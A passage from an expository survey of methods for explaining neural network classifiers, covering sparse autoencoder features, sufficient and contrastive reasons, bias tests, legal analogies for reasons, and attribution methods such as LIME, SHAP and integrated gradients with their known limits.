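The first step turns h into a much longer list of numbers z, called latents, most of which the function σ sets to zero. The second step approximates h by adding up one direction (a column of D) for each active latent. Training adjusts U, D, b and c so that this approximation, ĥ, is close to h while few latents are active at once. The set of directions is called a dictionary, and researchers hope each direction will match one of the network's own features.

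The latents still have to be named. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) follows a procedure in which a language model reads up to 15 texts on which a latent is most active and writes a short description, such as "terms related to measurements and quantities". A second copy of the model uses only that description to predict which of 100 other texts activate the latent. The accuracy of these predictions is the latent's interpretability score.

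Accurate reconstruction shows that the latents together preserve most of what the layer contains, and a high interpretability score shows that a latent's description predicts when it is active. Neither result establishes that the network uses the latent or processes it as a unit.

### How recovered features go wrong

Shi and colleagues collect the known failures, including splitting, where several narrow latents divide up what might be one feature. In an artificial test with exactly two underlying features, a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents scored better on the training objective than the best dictionary of two. A longer list of latents may therefore result from the training objective rather than from finer distinctions inside the network.

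Absorption is more troublesome for anyone testing the encoding claim. In the language model Gemma-2-2B, one latent was active for words beginning with S but inactive for "short", because a latent specific to "short" also carried the information about its first letter. The sparsity objective encourages this. Using two latents for "short", one for the initial and one for the word, incurs a penalty of 2 if each has the value 1. Building the initial into the word's own direction gives the same reconstruction with a penalty of 1. When researchers switched off the "short" latent, the model's preference for the correct letter fell sharply, so the model had registered the first letter, but someone who looked only at the S latent would conclude that it hadn't.

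The latents can also depend on the random seed, which sets the starting values for training. In one comparison, 94% of the latents from one run had a close match in a second run. Other training objectives gave different latents each time. A later study found that the unstable latents had little effect individually but together covered much the same part of activation space in every run. The network doesn't change between runs, so a description that fits a latent in only one run is a poor candidate for a feature of the network.

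People also readily find patterns that mean little. Bolukbasi and colleagues showed annotators groups of sentences that produced high values along a direction in the language model BERT. Annotators found a pattern in 80% of the groups for the model's own coordinates and 82% of those for random directions, but in only 14% of randomly chosen groups. One coordinate received three confident but incompatible descriptions, each based on a different collection of text. A label that sounds right on the strongest examples needs testing on different material, including inputs for which the label and its likely alternatives predict different values. For a supposed whisker detector, such inputs would include seals, dry grass and cats with their whiskers hidden.

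Korznikov and colleagues tested whether the usual scores distinguish a learned dictionary from a largely random one. They gave every latent a random initial direction and kept it within about 37 degrees of that direction during training (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8). These restricted dictionaries scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. For detecting a named concept with a single latent, the scores were 0.69 and 0.72, where guessing gives 0.50. On a test of editing one fact about a city without changing others, the restricted dictionaries scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72.

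One test used artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare. Four types of autoencoder each accounted for about 71% of the variation in these activations, which would normally be considered a good result. But three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%.

These findings are evidence against the scores more than against the method, as Korznikov and colleagues say. The restricted dictionaries were only partly random, because the rest of each autoencoder trained normally. When the directions were completely frozen, the score for editing facts dropped to about 0.6. Stricter tests do show a difference. Shi and colleagues report that autoencoders could reconstruct chess positions from a trained network with a score of 0.85, but only 0.01 from an untrained one. Still, a fluent description with a score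 of 0.9 is not good evidence that a latent's direction is one of the network's own features.

### Reading a neuron as a reason

*Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons* (Hornischer and Leitgeb, 2025) proposes describing each neuron by how strongly it counts for or against many propositions, such as "the image shows a 3" or "the review is positive", instead of giving it one name. This suits neurons that respond to several things.

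The calculation takes a sample of inputs and starts by treating them as equally likely. It multiplies each input's probability by e^a, where a is the neuron's activation on that input, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Inputs that excite the neuron thereby gain probability. The strength of the neuron as a reason for a proposition is

½ log (odds of the proposition afterwards ÷ odds before)

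A positive value counts for the proposition and a negative one against it. For example, a neuron might output the toy classifier's count, with the eight rows of the table as the sample. The odds that whiskers are present start at 1. Afterwards they are (e³ + 2e² + e) ÷ (e² + 2e + 1), which is e, or about 2.72, so the strength is 0.5. It is also 0.5 for pointed ears and for the indoor background, and about 0.76 for "the output is cat". A neuron that outputs 1 for whiskers and 0 otherwise also has a strength of 0.5 for whiskers, but its strength is 0 for ears and background. Distinguishing the two neurons therefore requires the whole profile of strengths.

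The strengths are based on how activations vary with the propositions, so alone they are evidence of encoding, much like a probe on a single neuron. Hornischer and Leitgeb therefore added interventions. In a network that reads handwritten digits, they took the 20 neurons in one layer that counted most strongly against a digit and pushed their activations in the opposite direction. For every digit except 1, the network then never gave that digit as its answer. Making it give a chosen digit was harder and succeeded about 60% of the time for most digits.

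They also tested a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on film reviews. In its last layer, they reversed and amplified the five neurons that counted most strongly for "positive" and set the five that counted most strongly against it to their average values. This flipped 97.9% of the correct "positive" answers to "negative". The corresponding change for "negative" flipped 98.6% of the correct "negative" answers.

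Changing ten of the layer's 896 neurons had large effects, which shows that the selected neurons can control the answer. The effects are weaker evidence of what the neurons normally do, because the interventions multiplied the activations by −5 or −7 before adding the average, which may produce values that no real review would. The neurons are also in the last layer, so close to the output that they may represent the answer the model is about to give rather than the sentiment of the review.

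## Features as a sufficient condition for the output

On the strong reading, "the classifier gave output O because the input has features F1 to Fn" means that every input with those features gets output O. This claim can be stated exactly in logic, and software can check it for some classifiers.

### Sufficient reasons

Adnan Darwiche and Auguste Hirth, in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, treat a classifier as a logical formula about yes/no features. The toy classifier outputs "cat" exactly when this formula is true:

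(W ∧ E) ∨ (W ∧ B) ∨ (E ∧ B)

Here ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not", so ¬B means that an indoor background is absent. A combination of present and absent features is an implicant of "cat" if every input with that combination gets the label "cat". It is a prime implicant if leaving out any of these conditions means it is no longer an implicant. A sufficient reason for an output is a prime implicant of that output that the input satisfies.

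W ∧ E ∧ B is an implicant of "cat" but not a prime one, because any two of the three features are enough. The prime implicants are the three pairs. The cat on the sofa has all three features, so its label has three sufficient reasons: {W, E}, {W, B} and {E, B}. The fox in the field has only one sufficient reason for its label, {W, E}. Absent features can also be reasons, as with the seal on the beach, which gets "not cat". Its only sufficient reason is {¬E, ¬B}, the lack of pointed ears and of an indoor background.

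The label "cat" for the cat on the sofa therefore has more than one sufficient reason. The number of sufficient reasons can grow quickly with the number of features. If a classifier requires at least 10 of 20 features and an input has all 20, the output has 184,756 sufficient reasons, one for each set of 10 features.

Darwiche and Hirth join all the sufficient reasons with "or" and call the result the complete reason. They allow "because" plus a list of features only when the list is the sole sufficient reason. By this rule, "cat because of the whiskers and pointed ears" is true of the fox in the field but false of the cat on the sofa, because there the room could have replaced either feature. The rule is stricter than ordinary speech, but it is useful because someone who hears only about the whiskers and ears will probably assume that the room didn't matter.

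A longer sentence avoids the problem. Darwiche and Hirth define "the decision would stand even if P were different, because Q" as true when Q is the only sufficient reason after P has changed. If the cat is moved outdoors, its features match the fox's row of the table, where {W, E} is the only sufficient reason. So the classifier would still output "cat" even if the background were not indoors, because of the whiskers and pointed ears.

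### Finding bias in the reasons

In one of Darwiche and Hirth's invented examples, a college would still admit an applicant called Susan even if her grades were low, because she passed the entrance exam and comes from a rich hometown. Explanations like this can reveal that a classifier relies on a feature it shouldn't. Darwiche and Hirth call such features protected, and call a decision biased if changing only protected features could alter the decision.

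A decision is biased, meaning that changing only protected features could alter it, exactly when every sufficient reason for it contains a protected feature. If some sufficient reason contains none, it still holds after the protected features change, so the decision stays the same. Conversely, if no change to the protected features alters the decision, the other features alone guarantee it, and some minimal set of them is a sufficient reason.

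A decision can be biased even if its sufficient reasons contain different protected features. Another invented college admits applicants with good grades who also passed the exam, are male, or come from a rich hometown. Bob is a man from a rich hometown who has good grades but failed the exam. His grades and sex are one sufficient reason for his admission, and his grades and hometown are another. He would still be admitted if only his sex or only his hometown were changed, so a test that varied one feature at a time would miss the bias.

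The sufficient reasons for an unbiased decision can also show that the classifier is biased. Suppose the indoor background is the protected feature in the toy example. The decision on the cat on the sofa is unbiased, because one of its sufficient reasons, {W, E}, doesn't include the background. But {W, B} is also a sufficient reason, and it does include the background. By a second theorem, if any sufficient reason includes a protected feature, the classifier makes a biased decision on at least one input. In this example, the decision on the hamster is biased, because the hamster would lose its "cat" label if someone photographed it outdoors.

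Both theorems cover only features that the classifier receives as inputs. The hypothetical hiring system that discriminated by university, hobbies and zip code would pass, because none of its reasons includes race.

### Computing a sufficient reason for a network

Some classifiers, including a few types of neural network, can be turned into a logical circuit with the same outputs. If the circuit has a suitable form, Darwiche and Hirth show how to compute the complete reason in time proportional to the circuit's size, however many sufficient reasons there are. For most networks, researchers instead use a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of constraints or proves that none exist.

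Kolárik, Fedyukovich and colleagues, in *Formally Explaining Neural Network Classification*, a survey of these methods, give a network small enough to check by hand. It takes three numbers between 0 and 4 and has two hidden units:

h₁ = relu(2x₁ + x₃),  h₂ = relu(−x₁ + x₂ − x₃)

The classifier gives the label c₁ if h₁ is at least 4h₂, and c₂ otherwise. For the input (1, 1, 3), h₁ is 5 and h₂ is 0, so the label is c₁.

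The basic method starts with all three numbers fixed and tries to free them one at a time. With x₁ free, the solver finds no value that changes the label, so x₁ stays free. With x₂ also free, it finds (0, 4, 3), which gets c₂, so x₂ stays fixed. Freeing x₃ instead allows (0, 1, 0), which also gets c₂, so x₃ stays fixed too. The result is {x₂ = 1, x₃ = 3}. Starting with x₂ would have given {x₁ = 1, x₃ = 3}, and {x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1} is also sufficient. As in the toy classifier, each pair is enough, and the one a person sees depends on the order in which the software tried the features.

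This method needs one solver query per feature, or 784 for an image of 28 by 28 pixels. A binary search frees whole groups of features at once and needs roughly k × log₂ m queries, where m is the number of features and k is the size of the largest reason. For the same image, that is about 200 queries if the largest reason has 20 pixels, but about 2,000 if it has 200, which is more than testing each pixel in turn. Other shortcuts use attributions to choose the order in which to test features, or skip the query for any feature that can change the label by itself, since it must belong to the reason.

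Each query also takes a lot of computation. A ReLU unit either outputs zero or passes its sum on, so 50 units allow up to 2⁵⁰ combinations, about a quadrillion. Solvers can rule out most of these in bulk, but this gets harder as more features become free.

### Reasons with ranges and relationships

An explanation is narrow if it fixes a numeric feature at its exact value. *Logic for Explainable AI* (Darwiche, 2023) discusses a decision tree that answers yes or no from a person's age and body mass index (BMI). For someone aged 42 with a BMI of 28, the complete reason only restates the input in the tree's intervals, as an age of at least 40 and a BMI from 27 up to 30. A newer notion, the general reason, widens the intervals as long as the answer stays the same. Here it gives an age of at least 18 with a BMI of at least 27, or an age of at least 40 with a BMI of at least 25, so a 20-year-old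 with the same BMI would get the same answer.

Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues (2025), in *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification*, go further and accept any formula about the inputs that guarantees the label. For the small network above, x₁ + x₃ ≥ 4 is such a formula. When it holds, h₁ is at least 4, and h₂ is zero because x₂ is at most 4. The formula constrains the sum of x₁ and x₃ without fixing either value.

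To find such formulas, their software gives a solver two statements, first that the input is exactly the one to explain, and second that the input lies in the permitted range and the network gives it a different label. The software then extracts a formula called a Craig interpolant from the proof that these statements contradict each other. The interpolant follows from the first statement, contradicts the second, and contains only the variables that both share, which are the network's inputs. Any permitted input that satisfies it must therefore get the same label as the input to explain.

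Labbaf and colleagues compared the methods on a network that predicts heart-attack risk from 13 inputs, with one hidden layer of 50 units. The table gives averages per explanation. A feature counts as freed if the explanation no longer requires it to have its exact original value.

| Type of explanation | Features freed | Conditions in the explanation | Solver queries | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
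| Minimal set of fixed features | 38% | 8.1 | 13 | 0.08 |
| Intervals | 79% | 9.3 | 40.4 | 0.53 |
| Interpolant | 100% | 51.0 | 1 | 0.04 |

The interpolants were the fastest and freed every feature, but few people would read 51 inequalities as an explanation. With one algorithm, simplification cut the average from 51 conditions to about 4 but raised the time from 0.04 seconds to 17.

Explaining each image took about 10 seconds for a handwritten-digit network with 784 inputs and 200 hidden units. Most of the algorithms produced 209 inequalities, and one produced over 67,000. Attempts to shorten these exceeded the two-hour limit for a set of 50 images. In a separate test, the time barely rose as the images grew from 10 by 10 to 50 by 50 pixels, but it rose sharply with each extra layer. Labbaf and colleagues think this is probably because their solver had no optimisations for neural networks.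 All of these networks are much smaller than an image classifier such as ResNet, which has tens of millions of parameters.

### Anchors

In 2018 Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin proposed a standard that is much easier to meet. It requires only that a set of features, called an anchor, nearly always keeps the label the same. The software holds those features fixed and varies the others at random. The share of trials in which the label stays the same is the anchor's precision, which has to reach a chosen threshold, such as 95%. The method doesn't need access to the classifier's weights, so it works on a classifier of any size.

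Suppose 2% of the sampled pictures with whiskers resemble the seal on the beach, with neither pointed ears nor an indoor background. The toy classifier labels the other 98% "cat", so whiskers alone are an anchor for "cat" but not a sufficient reason. Darwiche and Hirth regard anchors as approximations of sufficient reasons. They cite a classification of the errors in which an approximation is optimistic if it leaves out part of a sufficient reason and pessimistic if it includes features beyond those a sufficient reason needs.

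Kolárik and colleagues object that anchors and similar methods often produce explanations that contradict each other. For example, the seal has whiskers, which are an anchor for "cat", but it lacks pointed ears and an indoor background, which is a sufficient reason for "not cat". Two sufficient reasons can never conflict like this, because the classifier would have to give one input two labels.

A precision of 98% is good enough for many purposes, and a person may learn more from a short rule with a few exceptions than from a long one with none. But the exceptions can be the inputs that matter. The precision also depends on which pictures were sampled, and a wildlife camera on a beach would produce a very different sample.

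### Every input, but out of which set?

Sufficient reasons also depend on which inputs are allowed, even though they involve no sampling. In the small network, each input lies between 0 and 4. If x₂ could go up to 6, with the network and the input unchanged, {x₁ = 1, x₃ = 3} would no longer be sufficient. The input (1, 6, 3) gives h₁ = 5 and h₂ = 2, so the network outputs c₂. The other two pairs would still be sufficient.

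Kolárik and colleagues justify finite ranges by noting that a network learns from data within some range and behaves unpredictably far outside it. But even within the normal range of pixel values, most images are meaningless. If an explanation fixes only the pixels that show the cat's whiskers and ears, the other pixels could show static or an elephant, and the label would very likely change. To rule out every such replacement, a sufficient reason probably has to fix most of the cat and perhaps much of the sofa.

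Fixed pixels are also a poor substitute for the feature "has whiskers". They specify the exact brightness of one cat's whiskers in one position, which a photograph of another cat will almost never match. A guarantee over all values of the remaining pixels can therefore be rigorous and still cover almost no other pictures of cats.

One remedy is to consider only inputs within a small distance of the original. This shortens the reasons, but the guarantee then covers only near-copies of the original. If the classifier gives every input within that distance the same label, the empty set is sufficient, so the explanation contains no features.

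The other remedy is to consider only realistic images, which is closer to what people mean when they talk about whiskers and ears. Someone then has to decide which images are realistic, usually by training a second model to generate or recognise plausible pictures, and the guarantee is only as reliable as that model. In the toy table, deleting the row for the seal makes whiskers sufficient for "cat", because the other three rows with whiskers all have that label. A model trained on photographs of pets might well exclude that row, and the software would then certify that whiskers guarantee "cat" even though the classifier gives the seal a different label.

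### Giving a reason as a commitment

People hold each other to the reasons they give, even when no one has specified a set of inputs. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued this in his 1995 article *Giving Reasons* and again in his book *Thinking Like a Lawyer*. A reason is almost always broader than the decision it supports. Someone who carries an umbrella because rain is forecast implies that they will carry one whenever rain is forecast. Someone who gives to Oxfam because it feeds starving children should expect a friend to ask for a donation to another charity that does the same.

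Schauer calls this commitment presumptive, because other considerations can outweigh it. A doctor who prescribes a statin for one patient's high cholesterol has a reason to prescribe it to similar patients, but may have a stronger reason not to. Courts sometimes don't honour the commitment at all. In *Shelley v. Kraemer* (1948), the US Supreme Court refused to enforce racial restrictions on the sale of homes, reasoning that private discrimination becomes an act of the state when courts enforce it. The court was unwilling to apply that reason to every will, contract and trespass case that followed, which suggests to Schauer that it never took the reason very seriously.

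Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023), in *The Case Against Explainability*, argue that much of the value of reasons in law comes from their effect on human decision-makers, who deliberate more carefully when they have to justify the result. An explanation of a model's output has no such effect on the model. That seems right, and it makes explaining an output a different kind of commitment from giving a legal reason. A judge can decide later whether to follow a stated reason, but a trained network's weights already fix its label for every other input. The general claim that certain features suffice for the output is therefore true or false when someone makes it, and anyone who can run the network can look for exceptions.

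Legal theorists disagree about how much a stated reason commits a court to. Grant Lamond, in *Do precedents create rules?*, argues that a precedent creates a special kind of reason for later cases rather than a rule. This would explain why later courts may distinguish a precedent, which means deciding otherwise because of a relevant difference. Stevens (2020), in *Setting precedents without making norms?*, accepts that judges should give reasons but thinks they sometimes do better not to formulate a definite general norm.

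*Rules and Reasons in the Theory of Precedent* (Horty, 2011) develops a logic for this mixture of constraint and freedom. *Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers* (Liu, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) connects this logic to sufficient reasons, using the example of a company that sues a rival for misusing a trade secret. Two factors favour the company: the rival obtained the secret by deception, and the company had taken security measures. Two favour the rival: the information was available elsewhere, and the company had told outsiders. The court finds for the company and gives the deception as its reason.

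On Horty's model, the court has ranked deception above those two opposing factors together. A later court that faces deception and only one of those factors must also find for the company. But if the rival could have worked out the secret by taking the product apart, that is a new factor against the company, and the later court may decide either way despite the precedent. Liu and colleagues show that the condition that guarantees the outcome is "deception, and no possibility of reverse engineering", although the court never mentioned that reverse engineering was impossible.

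Feature explanations often seem to carry an unstated condition. "Cat because of the whiskers and pointed ears" may mean that these features are enough for the label unless another feature, such as a trunk, counts against it. This claim is weaker than strict sufficiency, but it can be tested if the explainer can list what would count against the label.

### When a feature changes sides

In Horty's model, each factor always favours the same side. But the moral philosopher Jonathan Dancy holds that a feature that counts for a verdict in one case can count against it in another, depending on what else is true. If a joke would embarrass someone, that is normally a reason not to tell it, but at a friendly roast it may be the reason to tell it.

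A feature can count towards a classifier's output in one input and against it in another. Suppose a classifier labels the short reviews "good" and "not bad" as positive, and "bad" and "not good" as negative. The word "not" counts towards "positive" next to "bad" and against it next to "good". The assumption that a feature always counts in favour of the same output is therefore false here.

*Particularism and Moral Theory* distinguishes principles of the form "under conditions D, the correct verdict is V" from principles of the form "conditions D always count in favour of V". In ethics, the second kind is less ambitious, since a person may doubt that any finite list of conditions settles a moral question and still believe that cruelty always counts against an action. For a classifier with a fixed list of yes/no features, the first kind is less ambitious. Darwiche and Hirth prove that every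 decision has at least one sufficient reason, so a principle of the first kind is always available, while the second kind can fail, as it does for "not". For "not bad", the sufficient reason is the two words together.

Dancy's objection therefore does not refute the strong reading, provided that the explanation names every feature and absence on which the guarantee depends. However, such a list may apply to very few inputs. For example, a classifier might output "yes" when an odd number of its 20 features are present. Changing any one feature changes the output, so the only sufficient reason for any output is the entire input. The explanation "Yes, because of all 20 features" is then true, but it implies nothing about the output for any other input.

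## Features as what the output depends on

"Cat because of the whiskers and pointed ears" can also mean that the classifier would not have answered "cat" without them. This is a claim about dependence, which differs from sufficiency. The classifier that checks whether an odd number of its features are present gives an answer that depends on every feature. But removing any one feature from the cat on the sofa doesn't change the toy classifier's label, because the other two suffice.

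### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have changed the output, such as "we would have approved the loan if your income had been $4,000 higher". For a classifier f and an input x, it is the altered input x′ that solves

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x)

where d measures the size of a change. Someone has to choose d, and the choice affects the answer. A lender might count a change of age as infinitely large, because an applicant can't act on it. If d measures the total change in pixel brightness, the nearest counterfactual to a photograph of a cat is usually an adversarial example, with the whiskers and ears intact.

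For separate features, *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) uses a logical version called a contrastive explanation. This is a minimal set of features where changing only those features can change the label. The fox in the field has two, {W} and {E}, because it would no longer be labelled "cat" if it lost either its whiskers or its ears. The cat on the sofa has three, {W, E}, {W, B} and {E, B}.

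Contrastive explanations and sufficient reasons determine each other. Every contrastive explanation shares at least one feature with every sufficient reason, because if changing the features in a contrastive explanation left a sufficient reason unchanged, that reason would still guarantee the old label. The sufficient reasons are exactly the minimal sets of features that overlap with every contrastive explanation, and the contrastive explanations are exactly the minimal sets that overlap with every sufficient reason.

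The simplest test of dependence removes one feature at a time. For the cat on the sofa, removing any one feature leaves the label unchanged, so by this test no feature mattered. That can't be right, because removing all three changes the label to "not cat". The label, like the forest fire with two arsonists, is overdetermined, meaning that the input contains more than enough to produce it.

One remedy is to remove features in groups, but 20 features form more than a million groups. Another is to ask whether a feature would make a difference if other features were absent. The whiskers do make a difference once the room is removed. Shapley values, described below, average over such cases.

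### Four attribution methods

Attribution methods need the output f(x) to be a number, either the classifier's score for a label or its decision, with 1 for "cat" and 0 for "not cat". They also need a baseline, x′, to replace the features they remove.

The plainest method, removal, repeats the test above with numbers. The attribution of feature i is

f(x) − f(x with feature i set to its baseline value)

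This works well if each feature contributes separately, but badly if one feature can substitute for another. For example, all three attributions for the decision on the cat on the sofa are zero.

LIME, which dates from 2016, makes many altered copies of the input and fits a simple formula to the classifier's outputs for them. Each copy z has a 1 for every feature it keeps and a 0 for every feature it loses. LIME chooses the weights w that minimise

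Σ π(z) × [f(z) − (w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + wₙzₙ)]²

where the sum runs over the copies and π(z) is larger for copies that resemble the original. The weights w₁ to wₙ are the attributions. (The full method also penalises long explanations.) LIME assumes that a weighted sum describes the classifier well enough in the neighbourhood of the input, and π decides how large that neighbourhood is. If all eight rows of the toy table count equally, each feature gets ½, because the label is "cat" in three of the four rows with that feature and one of the four without it. If only copies with at most one missing feature count, every output is "cat" and each feature gets 0.

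Shapley values come from a 1953 solution to the problem of dividing a game's winnings fairly among the players. For explanations, the players are the n features, and a value function v(S) gives the output when only the features in the set S are present. The attribution of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S with i added) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over all sets S that don't contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The formula amounts to adding the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging the change when feature i arrives. Suppose the baseline is a picture with none of the three features, such as the tree in the park. The second feature to arrive always turns "not cat" into "cat". Each feature comes second in two of the six orders, so each gets ⅓. Exact calculation takes too long for most models, and people generally use SHAP, a tool that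 Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, to estimate the values.

Integrated gradients, which Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan also proposed in 2017, suits networks whose output varies smoothly. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input and adds up the slope of the output along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

*Achieving descriptive accuracy in explanations via argumentation* sets out two of the axioms that Sundararajan and colleagues wanted attributions to satisfy. Sensitivity requires that if the input and baseline differ only in one feature and get different outputs, that feature receives a non-zero attribution. It also requires zero attribution for any variable on which the output never depends. Implementation invariance requires that two networks get the same attributions if they give the same output for every input.

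The toy decision is flat everywhere except at a sudden jump, so its gradient at the cat on the sofa is zero. This is correct but reveals almost nothing. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) uses gradients of step-like functions as an example of a nontrivial but uninformative explanation.

The methods often disagree in practice as well. In a comparison of six methods on four tasks, cited in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Sarpong and Commey argue that it usually makes no sense to ask which explanation is correct before stating the assumptions behind each.

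### Compared with what?

An attribution depends on the baseline with which the input is compared. With a black image as the baseline, integrated gradients give no credit to black pixels, because xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero for them, so a black cat's fur gets none. Height "doesn't matter in the NBA", according to the subtitle of a 2025 post by the statistician Christoph Molnar. Being two metres tall is ordinary among professional basketball players, so it earns little credit when a player is compared with the others.

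For the cat on the sofa, each feature's share of the decision depends on the baseline. If the baseline is the tree in the park, whiskers, ears and room get ⅓ each. If it is the armchair, which is also in a room, whiskers and ears get ½ each and the room gets nothing. If it is the toy fox on the shelf, which lacks only whiskers, all three get zero, because the classifier also labels the toy fox "cat" and there is no difference in the decision to divide up.

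The familiar explanation, which names the whiskers and ears but not the room, therefore matches the attributions if the comparison is with the armchair. People who give such explanations probably have a comparison like that in mind, since they want to know why the network detected a cat on the sofa and not just a sofa. But someone investigating whether the network relies on living rooms would need a different baseline, and a reader can't tell from the explanation alone which baseline the speaker used.

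SHAP usually compares the input with many others at once, and there are two common ways to do so. The interventional version keeps the features in S and fills in the rest from other inputs, whether or not the combination is realistic. The conditional version averages the output only over inputs that really have the features in S:

interventional: v(S) = average of f(x_S, X′ for the other features)
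conditional: v(S) = average of f(X) among inputs X with X_S = x_S

The interventional and conditional versions agree if the features are independent. Suppose that whiskers and pointed ears always occur together, in half of all pictures, and that a classifier uses only the whiskers. For a picture with both, the interventional version gives ½ to whiskers and 0 to ears. The conditional version gives ¼ to each, because either feature alone is enough to predict the output. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that only the interventional version guarantees zero for a feature the model doesn't use.

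That makes the interventional version the better test of the use claim. However, it runs the classifier on pictures with ears but no whiskers. Such pictures never occur in this example, and a real network may behave oddly on inputs unlike any in its training data.

A feature can also affect the output without being a sign of the right answer. Suppose one microphone records a voice and the hum of a fridge, a second records only the hum, and a model subtracts the second recording from the first. The hum carries no information about what the speaker said. *Explainable AI needs formalization* calls such variables suppressors and criticizes LIME, Shapley values, integrated gradients and counterfactual explanations for crediting them. But the model's output does depend on the second microphone, and the attribution is right about that. It would be a mistake, though, to conclude that the hum is evidence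 of the words.

Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, sort out such cases by defining the senses in which a feature can be irrelevant. The model's output may never change with the feature, the feature may have no statistical association with the true outcome, leaving it out may not make predictions worse, or changing it in the world may have no effect on the outcome. The second microphone is irrelevant in the second sense but not in the first. Raskutti and colleagues treat these as different scientific questions, so their answers can differ without contradicting each other.

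### Explaining the score or the decision

Different scores can lead to the same decisions. The toy classifier might compute W + E + B and answer "cat" when the total is at least 2, or compute 2W + 2E + B and answer "cat" when the total is at least 3. In the second score, any two features add up to at least 3 and any single one gives at most 2, so the labels are the same in all eight rows. The table gives the attributions for the cat on the sofa, in the order whiskers, ears, room.

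| Method and baseline | Decision | Score W + E + B | Score 2W + 2E + B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal, tree in the park | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 2, 2, 1 |
| Shapley, tree in the park | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 1, 1, 1 | 2, 2, 1 |
| Shapley, armchair | ½, ½, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 2, 2, 0 |
| Shapley, toy fox on the shelf | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 2, 0, 0 |
| Shapley, average of all eight rows | ⅙, ⅙, ⅙ | ½, ½, ½ | 1, 1, ½ |

With the tree in the park as the comparison, the whiskers count twice as much as the room for one score and equally for the other, and both results are correct. The two versions of the classifier make the same decisions, so the attributions for the decision can't reveal this difference. Someone who tells a user that "the whiskers mattered twice as much as the room" is describing the score, and the label doesn't support that claim.

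The contrast is sharper in the toy fox's row, where the whiskers get all the credit for the higher score and none for the decision, because the label would have been "cat" without them. Similarly, debts can lower a loan applicant's score without affecting the refusal. Most people who ask for an explanation want to know about the decision, but most attribution tools explain the score, because it varies smoothly and gives them more information.

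Applying integrated gradients to the decision does not avoid the problem. If a very steep ramp just below the threshold replaces the jump, the method gives ⅓ to each feature for the first version of the classifier, but about 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 for the second. The attributions differ because the straight line from the tree to the cat passes through fractional inputs, such as a picture with 0.65 of each feature. The first version's total for this input is 1.95, which is too low for "cat", but the second version's total is 3.25, which is high enough. Implementation invariance still holds, because the two versions differ on inputs like these. But no picture has 0.65 of an indoor background, so the attributions depend on how the classifier treats inputs it will never receive.

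*Signal or noise?*, a 2026 study, found a related effect in real networks trained on the same electrocardiograms from different random starting points. All of them performed well, but their attribution maps correlated at only about 0.52 on average. The study compares this result with implementation invariance, an axiom that covers only networks with identical outputs for every input. Equally accurate networks can have different outputs, so the variation may reflect real differences between them. It is still a good reason not to treat one network's map as a finding about the heart.

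### A theorem about what attributions can reveal

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) prove in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* that, for many methods, a positive attribution for income can be no better than a random guess at whether a higher income would help. People often read such an attribution as a sign that it would.

The theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its average output for the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the attribution that its own function would get alone. Shapley values and integrated gradients meet both conditions.

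The model must also come from a class flexible enough that its behaviour near the input doesn't determine its behaviour elsewhere, a condition neural networks easily meet. And the question must be about the model's behaviour near the input, in a region that doesn't contain the whole baseline. Under these conditions, no rule that uses the attributions to judge whether the model behaves in a certain way, such as giving a higher score when income rises, can beat a coin toss in the worst case over possible models. In that case, the rule's chance of recognising the behaviour when it is present and its chance of ruling it out when it is absent add up to at most 1, which is the total for a coin toss.

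An example with one feature shows why. Let income run from a baseline of 0 to the applicant's level of 1, and compare two models:

g(x) = x
h(x) = 3x up to x = 0.5, and 2 − x after that

Both g and h give 0 at the baseline and 1 for the applicant, so a complete method has to give income an attribution of 1 for each. But a slightly higher income raises the score under g and lowers it under h. Since the attribution is the same, no rule based on it can distinguish g from h. Linearity extends the argument to models that add up many such functions.

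Bilodeau and colleagues list several common uses of attributions that the result affects: describing a model's local behaviour, finding features it relies on by mistake, and advising people how to get a different decision. However, the result is about worst cases, so a network that happens to respond steadily to income would cause no trouble. The theorem limits what anyone can infer from methods that satisfy completeness and linearity together, as Shapley values do. Sarpong and Commey instead summarise it as proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, which is a different claim.

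Linear models don't have this problem, because their slope is the same everywhere and the attribution shows it. Plain gradients, which are not complete, also avoid it. At the applicant's income, the gradient is 1 for g and −1 for h, which correctly predicts the effect of a small enough change. The simplest solution is to change the income and run the model again. At an income of 1.1, g gives 1.1 and h gives 0.9. Bilodeau and colleagues report that rerunning the model repeatedly in this way can do better than many elaborate attribution methods once someone has stated exactly what they want to know.

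### The dispute over Shapley values

Since 2023 Joao Marques-Silva and Xuanxiang Huang have argued that Shapley values mislead people even when computed exactly. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient reason for the output and irrelevant otherwise. According to *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), an irrelevant feature can get a non-zero value, a relevant one can get zero, and an irrelevant one can outrank a relevant one.

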